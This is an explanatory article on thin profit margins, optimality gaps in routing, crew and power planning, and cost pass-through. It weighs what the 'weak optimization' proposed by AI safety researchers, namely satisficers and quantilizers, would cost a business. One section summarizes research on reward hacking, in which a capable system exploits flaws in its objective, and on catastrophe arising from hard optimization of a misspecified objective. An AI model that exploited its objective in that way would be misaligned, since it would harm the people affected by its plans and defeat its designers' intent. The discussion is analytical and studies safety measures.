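# Thin profit margins, one percent efficiency gains and the commercial cost of weak optimization

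## Profit margins, near-optimal plans and deliberately weak optimization

Airlines, trucking companies, grocers and wholesalers typically keep only a few cents of each dollar they take in as profit. Much of the rest goes on activities that software helps to plan, such as delivery routes, flight crew assignments and warehouse stock levels. The software looks for the cheapest plan. Some AI safety researchers have proposed building powerful AI systems that deliberately stop short of the best plan. Such a plan usually costs more, and a business with a thin margin has little profit to cover the difference. How serious that is depends on what the margin measures and how much of the firm's costs a plan can change.

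### Margins and return on capital

Take an invented delivery company with $100 million of yearly sales.

| Line of the income statement | $ million |
|---|---|
| Revenue | 100.00 |
| Operating cost (drivers, fuel, vans, depots, office) | 96.00 |
| Operating profit | 4.00 |
| Interest on loans | 1.00 |
| Tax, at 25% of the remaining 3.00 | 0.75 |
| Net profit | 2.25 |

Revenue is what customers pay. Operating cost is what the company spends on running the business, before interest and tax. Operating profit is the difference between the two, and operating margin is that profit divided by revenue, here 4%. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Beginners' Guide to Financial Statement* (2007) gives the same formula. Net profit is what remains after all costs, including interest and tax, and net margin is net profit divided by revenue, here 2.25%.

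Net margin depends partly on how much a company has borrowed and where it pays tax, so two companies running identical vans on identical routes can report different net margins. Operating margin excludes financing and tax, so it is a better measure of how a plan's cost affects a business.

A 4% profit margin is thin. The example company in an SEC staff handout, *What is an income statement?*, earns an operating profit of $375,000 on revenue of $835,000, a margin of 45%. It could absorb a good deal of waste before its survival became a concern.

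A thin margin is still quite compatible with a good investment. Owners care about what they earn on the money they have tied up, and that also depends on how many sales each dollar of capital supports:

return on capital = after-tax operating margin × (sales ÷ invested capital)

Suppose the delivery company has $20 million invested in vans, depots and working cash. Its operating profit after 25% tax is $3 million, or 3% of sales. Each dollar of capital supports five dollars of sales, so the return on capital is 15% a year, which most investors would welcome. Real industries show the same pattern. In NYU Stern's *Margin/ ROIC by Sector (US)* (2026), food wholesalers have an after-tax operating margin of 2.31% and a return on capital of 17.84%, while general utilities have a margin of 20.24% and a return of 5.99%. The wholesalers' annual sales are nearly eight times their capital, whereas the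 utilities need more than three dollars of plant and wires for each dollar of sales. Some industries, though, such as grocery retail, have both low margins and low returns. A thin margin means that revenue is only slightly above cost, and planning errors reduce that difference.

### Optimizers, optimality gaps and affected cost share

An operational optimizer is a program that takes a list of decisions, rules that any plan must obey, and an objective, usually total cost. It searches for the allowed plan with the best result on that objective. In vehicle routing, as *POMO+* (2025) describes it, the program looks for the cheapest set of routes that start and end at a depot and meet every customer's demand. For airline crews, it chooses sequences of flights that begin and end at a crew's home base. *HeuriGym* (2025), a benchmark for AI-written planning methods, lists the costs to minimize as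 wages, hotels and the flights that crew members take as passengers to get into position. A retailer's stock program sets how much of each product to hold and when to reorder. In unit commitment, a power company decides which plants run in which hours, given that each plant has a minimum load and must stay on or off for some time once it is started or stopped.

The optimality gap of a plan is how much more it costs than the cheapest feasible plan, as a percentage of the cheapest plan's cost. For example, a van that must leave a depot, visit three customers and return has three possible loops if direction doesn't matter. If the loops measure 100, 102 and 122 kilometres and each kilometre costs a dollar, the cheapest loop costs $100 and the other two have gaps of 2% and 22%.

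With twenty customers there are more than a billion billion possible loops, too many to check, so nobody knows the true optimum in advance. Solvers instead prove a bound, a cost that no plan can go below, and compare their best plan so far with it. If the solver has found the 102-kilometre loop and has proved only that no loop is shorter than 99, it reports a gap of about 3% when the true gap is 2%. (*Requirements for Early Quantum Utility and Quantum Utility* (2025), on vehicle routing, divides the difference by the bound, while the solver company Gurobi divides it by the cost of the plan. The two results are nearly the same when the gap is small.) The reported gap can therefore overstate how much money a better plan would save. According to Gurobi's *What is the MIPGap*, a solver has sometimes already found the best plan when the reported gap is still 40%, and it spends the rest of the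 run proving that nothing better exists.

Firms often stop short of a perfect plan, though they would take the cheapest one if finding it took no extra computing. By default, the solver Gurobi stops once the gap between its best plan and the bound on the optimum (*MIPGap*) is below 0.01%. Gurobi advises against setting the gap to zero, because each further reduction takes far more computing and gains less. Harder problems leave larger gaps. *Managing delay in tail assignment* (Baty and Parmentier, 2026) assigns individual Air France aircraft to as many as 600 flights and comes within 0.28% of the bound on average, in a few hours of computing. *Developing heuristic solution techniques for large-scale unit commitment models* (Kempke, Kunt and colleagues, 2025) tests shortcuts on models of the German power system in 2030. These shortcuts produced plans 20 to 100 times faster than Gurobi, with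 gaps from 1% to 35%. The paper also notes that the exact optimum may not mean much when the input data are uncertain.

The gap applies only to the costs that the plan can change. Better routes save fuel, driver hours and wear on the vans, but do not reduce depot rent or office salaries. The affected cost share is the part of a firm's total cost that a given plan or optimizer can change. If the delivery company's cheapest possible routes would cost $24 million of its $96 million total, the share is 25%, and a routing gap of 2% adds $480,000, or half a percent of total cost. IATA's *Airline profits hit record high but margins stay thin* (2025), from the airlines' trade association, reports that labour makes up 28% of airlines' total expenses. A crew planner's affected cost share cannot exceed that, and in practice it is a good deal smaller because the figure includes staff who never fly.

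*POMO+* cites industrial studies from 2007 in which transport costs fell by 5 to 30% after companies optimized their routes. These savings are on transport costs alone, and they compare companies before and after they optimized at all. They don't measure the difference between a very good plan and the best one, which is usually much smaller.

### Why anyone would want weak optimization

An optimizer's objective never includes everything its owner cares about. In Air France's aircraft assignments, for example, minimizing only operating cost, which is mainly fuel, tends to keep the most efficient aircraft in the air, with short stops between flights. One late arrival then delays the departures that follow. Baty and Parmentier compared plans made this way with plans that also counted the expected cost of delay, over 129 past planning problems. The first set of plans was exactly optimal for operating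 cost, but counting delay cut the total cost by 62% on average, with operating cost 21% higher and delay cost 79% lower. These figures overstate the practical benefit, because airlines add time buffers that the first set of plans lacked.

Unmodelled harm is damage that a plan does but its objective does not count. Once someone notices the harm, the obvious remedy is to add the missing term to the objective and keep optimizing hard, as Baty and Parmentier did. Weak optimization is for harm that nobody has noticed yet.

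*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has a small numerical example that illustrates why those omissions should matter more near the top of the ranking than in the middle. An AI system has three possible answers to a request. It works from a score that puts 60% of the weight on how acceptable the answer really is and 40% on an irrelevant feature.

| Answer | How often it comes up without optimization | True acceptability | Score |
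|---|---|---|---|
| First | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Second | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Third | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The score correctly ranks the first common answer above the second, so someone testing the system on ordinary cases would conclude that the score was sound. Yet the rare third answer, which is the worst, gets the highest score because of the irrelevant feature. An answer drawn at random has an average acceptability of about 0.74, and always picking the top score lowers that to 0.4. These numbers are illustrative, and a different set could have put the best answer on top. In general, though, a plan can reach the top of a ranking by being good or by being wrongly scored, and a harder search finds more of the wrongly scored plans. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives a simpler example, in which a random pick from a large heap with one rotten apple is very likely safe, whereas selecting as hard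 as possible may leave only bad apples to choose from.

Estimation error alone has the same effect, even when the objective omits nothing. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, simulated a program that assigns refugees to cities to raise employment, in which no assignment could beat a random one. The usual evaluation method, which judges the chosen assignments with a predictive model, still reported gains of around 60%, because the optimizer had picked the assignments that the model overrated. A firm deciding what the last percent is worth therefore has reason to ask whether that gain would appear in practice.

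Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study a world where the things a person values compete for limited resources and the objective mentions only some of them. If optimization converges, it leaves every unmentioned thing at its lowest possible level. Under further conditions, the person's overall well-being falls without limit. In one of their examples, a content feed optimizes for advertising revenue and quality of engagement but ignores diversity and community well-being, and overall value rises at first, then levels off and falls. The result requires that the neglected quantity can fall very far, which is often not the case in ordinary routing. Legal caps on driving hours, for instance, limit how tired a route plan can make a driver. With today's route planners, the likely harms are late parcels and worn-out staff, which matter but are hardly catastrophic.

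The safety argument is mostly about more capable systems with a wider reach. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) grant that most known cases of reward hacking, where a system exploits a flaw in its objective, have been benign. But they prove that under certain conditions a sufficiently capable system pursuing a fixed objective about outcomes produces catastrophe, while random or simple behaviour stays safe. For example, a software agent that maintains an energy grid's code would struggle to get a change accepted if it acted at random, let alone do serious damage, so the danger comes from competence. They also show that limiting capability by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still yields something valuable. That result is attractive to a business, but proving that a right amount exists does not show where to set it.

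Weak optimization, also called mild or soft optimization, means deliberately stopping short of the highest-scoring plan to limit harm from errors in the objective. The reference entry *Mild optimization* gives the example of a system that is asked for one pink car, paints one car pink and stops, without continuing to improve the twentieth decimal place of its score. Weak optimization has two standard designs.

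A satisficer accepts any plan that meets a set threshold, such as any set of routes that costs less than $25 million. *Mild optimization* points out that this rule doesn't exclude extreme plans, so a satisficer may still choose the plan its designers feared.

A quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution of plans, such as those human dispatchers tend to draw up, and picks at random from the best tenth or hundredth of them. Plans that a dispatcher would almost never choose stay improbable however well they score. Jessica Taylor, who proposed the design, proved a limit on the expected harm. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes the result.

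Neither design repairs a bad objective. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, treats limits on optimization as a central defence but warns that less pressure does not fix an unreliable score. MIRI, the research institute where Taylor worked, also expected such systems to reduce the benefits of advanced AI along with the risks. For a company, the lost benefit would be a deliberate optimality gap, larger than the 0.01% that a solver allows by default. Money lost to caution reduces profit as much as money lost to poor software, and a rival that optimizes harder may avoid the loss.

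## How a one percent cost difference changes profit

If prices, sales and rivals' plans stay the same, a firm can use its income statement to calculate how much profit it loses with a weaker plan. In reality, prices respond to costs, and the response depends on whether rivals face the same change. Holding all three fixed makes the effect of a thin margin easier to see.

### The leverage formula

Suppose a firm using its cheapest feasible plan has revenue R and operating margin m. Its operating profit is mR and its operating cost is the rest, (1 − m)R. The plan can change a share s of that cost, which comes to s(1 − m)R. A plan with optimality gap g makes this part of the cost larger by the fraction g, so total cost rises by g·s·(1 − m)R. With revenue fixed, all of that comes out of profit. Dividing by the original profit, mR, gives

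proportional fall in operating profit = g · s · (1 − m)/m

The delivery company described earlier has a margin of 4%, and its routes account for 25% of its costs. If its routes cost 2% more than they need to, profit falls by 0.02 × 0.25 × 0.96/0.04, or 12%. That is the same $480,000 as before, out of an operating profit of $4 million. The change looks much smaller when expressed as a margin, which falls from 4% to 3.52%.

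The last factor, (1 − m)/m, is cost divided by profit. It converts a percentage of cost into a percentage of profit, and for the delivery company it is 24.

Profit disappears when the proportional fall reaches 100%. Solving for g gives the break-even gap:

break-even gap = m / ((1 − m) · s)

The delivery company's profit would disappear if its route costs rose by 16.7%, because its $4 million profit is one sixth of the $24 million it spends on routes.

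| Operating margin | Multiplier (1 − m)/m | Profit lost to a 1% gap on a quarter of costs | Break-even gap on all costs | Break-even gap on a quarter of costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 24.8% | 1.0% | 4.0% |
| 2% | 49 | 12.3% | 2.0% | 8.2% |
| 4% | 24 | 6.0% | 4.2% | 16.7% |
| 10% | 9 | 2.3% | 11.1% | 44.4% |
| 20% | 4 | 1.0% | 25.0% | 100.0% |

The multiplier rises faster as margins get thinner. A drop in margin from 20% to 10% adds 5 to the multiplier, while a drop from 2% to 1% adds 50. Trucking companies, with margins of a few percent, are in the upper rows.

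The formula uses the operating margin, but published comparisons often give the net margin. *Industry Outlook* (Owens Thomsen, 2026), a briefing by IATA's chief economist, lists net margins of 1.0% for food wholesalers, 2.0% for airlines, 8.5% for the whole market and 20.8% for software. Using the airlines' 2.0% in the formula would give a multiplier of 49, about twice the correct value.

A worse plan reduces a company's tax but not its interest, so the effect on net profit has to be calculated separately. In the delivery company's case, the extra $480,000 cuts profit before tax from $3 million to $2.52 million and net profit from $2.25 million to $1.89 million. Net profit therefore falls by 16%, compared with 12% for operating profit. Because the company pays $1 million of interest, it also breaks even at a smaller routing gap, 12.5%, than it would without debt.

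The gap g can be measured from the cheapest plan or from the current one. A firm's accounts reflect the plans it actually used, which already have gaps, so with real accounts it is easiest to treat g as extra cost relative to the current plan. For small gaps, the choice of baseline hardly matters. A firm 2% above the cheapest plan would save 1.96% of its current affected cost by closing the gap.

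### Airlines in 2026

In June, IATA (2026) forecast that the world's airlines would take in $1,165 billion this year and spend $1,117 billion on operations. That would leave an operating profit of $48 billion, and a net profit of $23 billion after interest, tax and other items. This was still IATA's latest outlook in early December.

Airlines' operating costs of $1,117 billion are about 23 times their operating profit of $48 billion. If every operating cost rose by 1% and fares stayed the same, operating profit would fall by $11.2 billion, or 23%. Net profit would fall by more than a third, assuming tax relief of 25%. Averaged over 5.1 billion passengers, operating costs are about $220 each, including cargo costs, so a 1% increase would take about $2.20 from an operating profit of about $9.40 per passenger.

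No single plan governs all of an airline's costs, so the separate items are more informative.

| Cost | $ billion | 1% of it, $ billion | As a share of operating profit | Rise that would eliminate operating profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All operating costs | 1,117 | 11.2 | 23% | 4.3% |
| Fuel | 350 | 3.5 | 7.3% | 13.7% |
| Labour | 271 | 2.7 | 5.6% | 17.7% |
| A plan governing 5% of costs | 56 | 0.56 | 1.2% | 86% |

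A flight plan that burns 1% more fuel than necessary therefore costs about 7% of operating profit. Good solvers leave much smaller gaps. Gurobi's default tolerance of 0.01%, applied to the entire fuel bill of the world's airlines, comes to $35 million, or 0.07% of their profit. The average gap of 0.28% that Baty and Parmentier reached on Air France's aircraft assignments would cost about 2% of profit if it applied to all fuel.

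These percentages depend heavily on the year, as the following table shows with figures from Owens Thomsen and from IATA's forecast for 2026, issued the previous December.

| Year | Operating expenses, $ billion | Operating profit, $ billion | 1% of expenses as a share of profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 795 | 43.1 | 18% |
| 2022 | 727 | 11.3 | 64% |
| 2023 | 864 | 66.1 | 13% |
| 2024 | 938 | 70.7 | 13% |
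| 2025 (estimate) | 989 | 76.4 | 13% |
| 2026 (December 2025 forecast) | 981 | 72.8 | 13% |
| 2026 (June 2026 forecast) | 1,117 | 48.0 | 23% |

The table leaves out 2020 and 2021, when the pandemic produced operating losses and there was no profit to take a share of.

Between the two forecasts for 2026, war in the Middle East disrupted traffic and raised the price of jet fuel, which IATA now expects to average $152 a barrel, up from $90 in 2025. The cost of a 1% fuel gap rose from $2.5 billion to $3.5 billion, while operating profit fell. As a share of operating profit, the cost therefore rose from 3.5% to 7.3%, even though planning had not become any worse. The 2022 percentage is even less informative about planning because profit that year was close to zero, so even a small cost was a large share of it.

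An average over several years is probably a better guide to what a plan is worth. Bad years matter more for survival, because an airline that could comfortably absorb a 1% cost disadvantage in 2025 might run short of cash in 2026. Thin profits are also normal for the industry. According to IATA's *Profits and Margins to Shrink in 2026* (2026), airlines as a whole have never had a net margin above 5%.

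Net profit per passenger also varies widely by region. IATA expects a profit of $7.50 in Europe and $0.40 in Africa, and a loss of $21.40 in the Middle East. An extra 40 cents of after-tax cost per passenger would eliminate the net profit of an average African carrier. The formula is not useful for a Middle Eastern carrier that is already losing money.

The same accounts also show how much the profit calculation depends on the assumption of fixed prices. The fuel bill is set to rise by $98 billion in 2026, which is more than the whole operating profit of 2025. Airlines remain profitable because fares went up as well. A single airline that burned too much fuel could not count on higher fares to cover the cost.

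### When the plan governs little of the cost

When a firm's profit margin is thin, a slightly worse plan takes a large share of profit only if it covers enough of the firm's spending. If a plan governs 5% of an airline's costs and costs 1% more than the best available plan, it adds 0.05% to total cost and reduces operating profit by 1.2%. It would have to cost 86% more to eliminate the profit, and the airline would notice the problem long before then. Even if the airline's margin were 1%, the 1% gap would take only about 5% of profit.

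IATA expects airlines to use 104 billion gallons of jet fuel this year, or about 2.5 billion barrels, so a price rise of 23 cents a barrel would cost them as much as the 1% gap. The price has just risen by $62 a barrel. A manager looking at the year's results could not detect the planning loss among price changes that large.

The small loss from a weaker planner can still matter because it recurs every year, whereas fuel prices go down as well as up and affect competitors too. Losses from separate plans also add up. If an airline has ten plans that each govern a different 5% of its costs, and each is 1% too expensive, the total loss is 0.5% of all costs, or about 12% of operating profit. Using cautious optimizers everywhere is therefore a much bigger commercial decision than using one for crew hotels.

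A large percentage improvement can be worth very little for the same reason. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the logistics company FM Logistic improved its routing by 10.4% over solutions that were already heavily optimized, so mature planning software may have more than a fraction of a percent left to gain. But the saving was a little over 15,000 kilometres a year. *How FM Logistic tackled the traveling salesman problem at warehouse scale* (Klimowicz and Nawalgaria, 2026) explains that the routes are those of warehouse operators in Poland. Even at a walking pace of 5 kilometres an hour, the saving is about 3,000 hours, or roughly a year's work for two people. That is worth having, but it seems unlikely to decide whether a logistics company survives.

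### Why a high-margin firm still chases 0.7%

Small gains also matter to very profitable companies such as Google. Its data centres use a program called Borg to assign computing jobs to machines. The assignment matters because a machine can run out of memory while its processors still have time to spare, which wastes the spare processing capacity.

AlphaEvolve is an AI system from Google DeepMind that searches for better algorithms. Language models propose programs, automated tests score them, and the system builds further proposals on the most promising ones. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a simple rule that the system found for Borg, the software that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centers. The rule recovers 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources on average, and by May 2025 Google had been using it for more than a year.

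Suppose a hypothetical company of a similar kind has revenue of $300 billion, an operating margin of 30% and computing costs of $40 billion. Saving 0.7% of its computing costs would add $280 million a year to its operating profit of $90 billion, an increase of about 0.3%. The company would be in no danger without the saving, but $280 million pays for a great many engineers and easily justifies spending a few million dollars on the search for it.

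A very small firm can have the opposite problem. A van company with revenue of $1 million and a margin of 2% earns $20,000. If routes make up a quarter of its costs, a 1% routing gap costs it $2,450, which is 12% of its profit but too little to pay a specialist to look for it. Whether a firm pursues the last percent therefore depends on how much money it would save and how much the search would cost. The share of profit is a better guide to whether the firm can survive without the saving. Arguments that competition forces firms to optimize harder need to separate these two questions, because a rich company may optimize very hard with no threat to its survival.

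Cheaper search should shift that balance for smaller firms. In July, Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius (2026) announced in *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* that any Google Cloud customer could use the system. If a good planner costs a few hundred dollars to build, a gain of $2,450 a year justifies building one.

An efficiency gain can also be worth more than the cost it saves. Google can use its recovered capacity to run more jobs on the same machines. When computing is scarce, those extra jobs may earn more than the machines cost. The formula leaves out this extra revenue because it holds sales fixed.

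AlphaEvolve's results also show why the affected share of costs matters. In the 2025 announcement, a 23% speed-up of one operation used to train Google's Gemini models cut total training time by 1%, which implies that the operation took up about a twentieth of training time. Newer results from Google DeepMind include a 20% cut in the extra data that Google's Spanner database writes to storage for each request, and a cut of nearly 9% in the storage space that software takes up. These are also large improvements to parts of a system, and they do not translate directly into a share of Google's total costs.

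### Surviving below the cost of capital

Investors usually set a higher minimum than the zero operating profit used so far. They expect a firm to earn at least its cost of capital, which is the average return its lenders and shareholders could expect from other investments of similar risk, weighted by how much money each group has provided. IATA puts the cost of capital for airlines at 8.5% in 2026 and expects them to earn a return of 4.3%.

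To earn 8.5% on the same capital, with tax taking the same proportion, airlines would need about $95 billion of operating profit. If fares stayed the same, they would have to cut operating costs by $47 billion, or 4.2%. The industry already falls short of that return, even without a deliberately weaker planner. The war is not the only cause. IATA's *Global Outlook for Air Transport* (2026) puts the return at 5.8% in 2019 and 6.9% in both 2023 and 2024, the highest since 2019, and calls the shortfall a long-standing structural weakness.

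Airlines keep flying anyway, largely because they have already bought or leased their aircraft. Once an airline has an aircraft, a flight is worth operating if its revenue covers the costs that cancelling it would save, such as fuel, crew and landing fees, even if buying the aircraft was a poor investment. The airline could sell the aircraft, and might get a good price while new ones are in short supply. But the buyer would probably fly it, so the industry's capacity would stay much the same.

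Operating profit understates the cash a struggling airline can use to absorb higher costs. IATA expects airlines to earn $156.5 billion this year before interest, tax, depreciation, amortization and aircraft rent, over three times their operating profit. A 1% rise in all operating costs would take 7% of that sum, compared with 23% of operating profit. Airlines must still pay rent and interest from this money, but depreciation uses no cash in the current year because it spreads the price of aircraft over the years after purchase. An airline can therefore report an operating loss and keep paying its pilots for some time. It runs into difficulty when its aircraft wear out and it has to ask investors for more money. A heavily indebted airline may run into difficulty much sooner, when a loan falls due.

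The break-even gap is therefore only a rough guide to commercial danger. A firm can fail before reaching it or keep operating for years after passing it.

Some of the airlines' low return is also deliberate. Since the pandemic they have held much more cash, which ties up more capital and lowers the return on it. IATA accepts that this may be inefficient in a narrow sense but considers it key to survival under extreme stress. It also expects airlines to put resilience ahead of efficiency by keeping more staff in reserve, and forecasts that output per employee will fall by about 0.5% this year. Half a percent of the labour bill is $1.4 billion, or nearly 3% of operating profit. Part of that fall comes from training new recruits and would happen anyway. Even so, companies with a 4% margin are choosing to pay for some slack. Because the practice is widespread, an airline that does so need not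 fall far behind its competitors.

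## Cost differences that rivals share and those that one firm bears

When prices can respond to costs, an extra 1% of cost may take nearly all of a thin-margin firm's profit or only a small part of it, depending on which other firms bear the same extra cost.

Pass-through is the fraction of a cost change that shows up in the price customers pay. If a trucking company's cost per delivery rises by $1 and its price rises by 60 cents, pass-through is 60%. A common cost change, such as a fuel tax, affects all competitors alike. A firm-specific cost difference is an advantage or handicap that only one firm has, such as a route planner its rivals lack. RBB Economics' *Cost pass-through* (2014), a review for Britain's Office of Fair Trading, concludes that firms typically pass on less of a cost change when it affects only them.

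Some studies instead measure pass-through as an elasticity, the percentage change in price for a 1% change in cost. The two measures nearly agree when margins are thin, because price is then close to unit cost. They differ a great deal when the cost is a single item such as fuel.

### Price competition over identical goods

Suppose two firms sell the same product, each can supply any quantity at a cost of $100 a unit, and buyers always choose the lower price. If one charges $102, the other can charge $101.99 and take every sale. The undercutting continues until the price reaches $100 and neither firm earns anything above its cost. Economists call this Bertrand competition.

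Now one firm gets a better planner, which cuts its cost per unit to $99. It can charge a cent less than $100, take the whole market and keep 99 cents on every unit, so customers get almost none of the saving. If both firms get the planner, they undercut each other again until the price reaches $99. Customers then get the whole saving, and neither firm makes a profit, as before.

Contract auctions can work much the same way. RBB Economics notes that when bidders know each other's costs, the supplier with the lowest cost wins at a price set by the second-lowest cost. A planner that cuts the winner's costs therefore adds to the winner's profit, while one that cuts the runner-up's costs lowers the price.

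Few real markets are this harsh. A trucking company can't double its fleet overnight to serve its rival's customers, and firms with somewhat different costs often survive in the same market.

### Quantity competition among 24 firms

In Cournot competition, each firm chooses how much to supply, and the price settles at the level where customers will buy the total. This reasonably describes an industry whose firms commit capacity in advance, as airlines do when they schedule seats.

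In a hypothetical market, 24 identical firms each have a cost of $100 per unit and no fixed costs. The price in dollars is 125 minus total output, so each extra unit lowers the price by $1 for every firm.

Consider one firm with unit cost c and output q, facing a price P. Its profit is (P − c)q. A little more output earns the margin P − c on the extra amount, but it also lowers the price on the q units the firm already sells. The firm expands until the gain and the loss are equal:

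q = P − c

Calculus gives the same condition, by differentiating (125 − total output − c)q with respect to q while rivals' output stays fixed. Each firm's output therefore equals its margin in dollars, and its profit is the square of that margin. Adding up all 24 conditions gives a total output of 24P minus the sum of the firms' unit costs. Total output is also 125 − P, so

P = (125 + sum of the 24 unit costs) / 25

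When every firm's unit cost is $100, the price is 2,525/25, or $101. Each firm sells one unit and earns $1 on revenue of $101, a margin of about 1%. The table shows what happens when unit costs change by 1%, first for one firm and then for all of them.

| Unit costs | Price | Output of the firm that changes | Its profit | Profit of each other firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at $100 | $101.00 | 1.00 | $1.00 | $1.00 |
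| One at $99, the rest at $100 | $100.96 | 1.96 | $3.84 | $0.92 |
| All at $99 | $100.04 | 1.04 | $1.08 | $1.08 |
| One at $101, the rest at $100 | $101.04 | 0.04 | $0.0016 | $1.08 |
| All at $101 | $101.96 | 0.96 | $0.92 | $0.92 |

If only one firm saves a dollar, its profit almost quadruples. Its profit would only double if prices and sales stayed fixed, but the firm also nearly doubles its output. If all 24 firms save the dollar, each firm's profit rises by 8 cents. Customers gain about $23.50 in total from the lower price, while the firms together gain $1.96.

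A firm loses nearly all its sales and 99.8% of its profit if it alone pays an extra dollar per unit, but it loses 8% of its profit if all its rivals pay the extra dollar too.

When 24 firms compete and the demand line is straight, pass-through is 4% for a cost change at one firm and 96% for a change that all of them share. For n firms, the fractions are 1/(n + 1) and n/(n + 1), so a firm with more competitors can recover more of a shared cost and less of a cost that it alone bears.

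A 1% gap on a quarter of costs raises unit cost from $100 to $100.25. If only one firm has that gap, its profit falls by 42%, compared with 25% if prices were fixed. If every firm has it, each firm's profit falls by 2%.

Grey and Ritz (2019), in *Pass-through & political economy*, use a formula that links such losses to pass-through:

change in profit ≈ −2 × (1 − pass-through) × increase in the firm's cost at its old output

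The factor of 2 appears because the firm loses margin on each sale and also loses sales. In the example, a dollar of common cost reduces profit by 2 × 0.04 × $1, or 8 cents. The formula is accurate for small changes when a firm's output is proportional to its margin, as it is here.

Grey and Ritz apply the formula to a carbon price of $50 a tonne on American airlines. This would have cost the airlines $8.6 billion on their 2014 emissions. By the formula, they would lose the full $8.6 billion in profit if they passed on half of that cost, and $1.7 billion if they passed on 90%.

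#### How much depends on the example

Two features of the 24-firm market make the contrast unusually sharp. One is the straight demand line. RBB Economics give a more general formula for common cost changes when unit costs do not vary with output:

pass-through = 1 / (1 + θ(1 + E))

Here θ measures how weak competition is. It is 1 for a monopoly, 1/n for n identical Cournot firms and 0 for perfect competition. E measures the curvature of demand and is 0 when demand is a straight line. A monopolist facing straight-line demand passes on half of a cost rise, while perfect competitors pass on all of it. If the remaining customers become much less sensitive to price as it rises, E is negative and pass-through can exceed 100%. A shared cost increase can then raise profits.

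The other feature is the absence of fixed costs. Suppose instead that the same market has four firms, each with a unit cost of $100 and a fixed cost of $20 for depots and offices. At a price of $105, each firm sells five units for $525 and makes a profit of $5 after the fixed cost, again a margin of about 1%. If one firm's unit cost rises to $101, it keeps 84% of its sales but loses $2.36. If all four firms' unit costs rise to $101, each firm's profit falls by 39%, far more than the 8% in the example with more firms.

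A firm can therefore have a thin operating margin and still earn a comfortable markup on each extra sale. Most of an airline's costs on a scheduled flight are the same whether or not the last seat sells, so a slightly inefficient airline is more like one of the four firms than one of the 24. It would keep most of its passengers but might still lose its profit. A cost that all such firms share can also hurt them considerably, even though none falls behind the others.

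### Loyalty, location and product differences

In the models so far, buyers do not care which firm they buy from. In practice, a shopper may prefer the nearest store, and a traveller may prefer the airline where she collects points. Such preferences let a firm with slightly higher costs charge a little more without losing all its customers.

Suppose two petrol stations stand at opposite ends of a road, with drivers spread evenly along it. Each driver buys one tank of fuel, which costs the station $100 to supply, and driving the full length of the road costs a driver $1. Each station can then charge $101, since a small price cut would attract only the drivers near the middle.

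If one station's cost rises to $101, its best price is $101.67. The other station can raise its price to $101.33, because the first is now a weaker competitor. The first station serves a third of the drivers instead of half and keeps 44% of its profit. In the 24-firm market, it would have kept almost nothing. If the road is longer and costs $4 to drive, each station starts with a margin of about 4%, and the same cost increase reduces the first station's profit by only 16%.

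If both stations' costs rise by a dollar, both prices rise by a dollar and neither station loses anything, because every driver still buys a tank. This holds however long the road is. In this example, differences between firms soften only the effect of a cost increase that one firm bears alone.

RBB Economics built a version of this model in which the two firms also choose their quality, and found that many outcomes are possible, including a price that falls when cost rises. A planner that cuts delivery costs but makes parcels late, or delivers them on time at a higher cost, changes the quality of the service as well as its cost.

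### Estimates from shops, petrol stations and airlines

Few studies measure both kinds of pass-through together. Ashenfelter, Ashmore and colleagues (1998), in *Identifying the Firm-Specific Cost Pass-Through Rate*, did so for Staples, an American office supply chain that wanted to merge with its competitor Office Depot. They matched 30 products that both chains sold and collected monthly prices and costs for 1995 and 1996 from about 500 Staples stores. They then estimated how Staples' price moved with its own cost, holding Office Depot's cost constant and allowing for differences between stores, products and months.

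When only Staples' cost fell by 1%, its price fell by about 0.15%. When Office Depot's cost also fell by 1%, Staples' price fell by about 0.85%. Leaving out Office Depot's cost gave an estimate of 0.57%, which mixes the two effects. A study that does not separate cost changes shared by rivals from those limited to one firm can therefore badly overstate how much of its own savings a firm passes on.

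Ashenfelter had testified about these results for the Federal Trade Commission, which opposed the merger, and the companies criticized the sample. Pens made up 17 of the 30 products but only 2.3% of Staples' sales, and 27 of the products were items on which shoppers compare prices. The economists replied that a second set of products, matched by the companies' expert, gave nearly identical results. This supports the gap between the two pass-through rates for goods of this kind, but doesn't show how Staples priced other goods, such as desks. RBB Economics reviewed the wider evidence sixteen years later and found some support for higher pass-through of common costs, but no clear evidence on the size of the difference.

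Fuel taxes on small Greek islands provide a cleaner test of common cost changes, because a tax affects every petrol station at once and drivers cannot easily fill up elsewhere. Genakos and Pagliero (2022) used daily prices to study unexpected changes in excise duty and found that pass-through was 40% on islands with one seller and rose to 100% where there were four or more. Prices also adjusted about 60% faster in the more competitive markets. A follow-up on value-added tax, *VAT Pass-Through and Competition*, found pass-through of 50% under monopoly and around 80% in more competitive markets. The Cournot formula with straight-line demand predicts 50% for one seller and 80% for four, which is close to the value-added tax results but below the full pass-through of excise duty.

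Airlines are harder to study. The price of crude oil fell by 66% between June 2014 and December 2015. Gayle and Lin (2020), in *Cost Pass-through in Commercial Aviation*, report that the four largest American airlines cut their fuel expenses by more than 30% from 2014 to 2015, while average fares fell by less than 5%. Fuel had been about 32% of their operating costs, so they saved roughly 10% of those costs and, at first sight, kept at least half of the saving.

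Gayle and Lin examined more than 600,000 observations of domestic fares from mid-2013 to the end of 2015. On average, a 1% fall in the oil price went with a 0.065% rise in fares, and the relationship was negative for 87% of the air travel products they studied. They attribute this partly to hedging, the use of financial contracts to fix the price of future fuel. An airline that has locked in a high price gains less than its competitors when oil becomes cheaper, so the same change in the oil price affects each airline's costs differently. Cheap petrol also makes driving more attractive, which affects demand for short flights.

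Removing the estimated effect of hedging moves the average response to almost exactly zero. Removing the effect of distance as well gives 0.66, but that assumes routes one mile long, so it's not a realistic estimate for any flight. The estimated hedging effect also conflicts with a simple model, in which hedging would not change fares at all. A purely financial hedge pays out the same amount however much the airline flies, and the last gallon still costs the market price.

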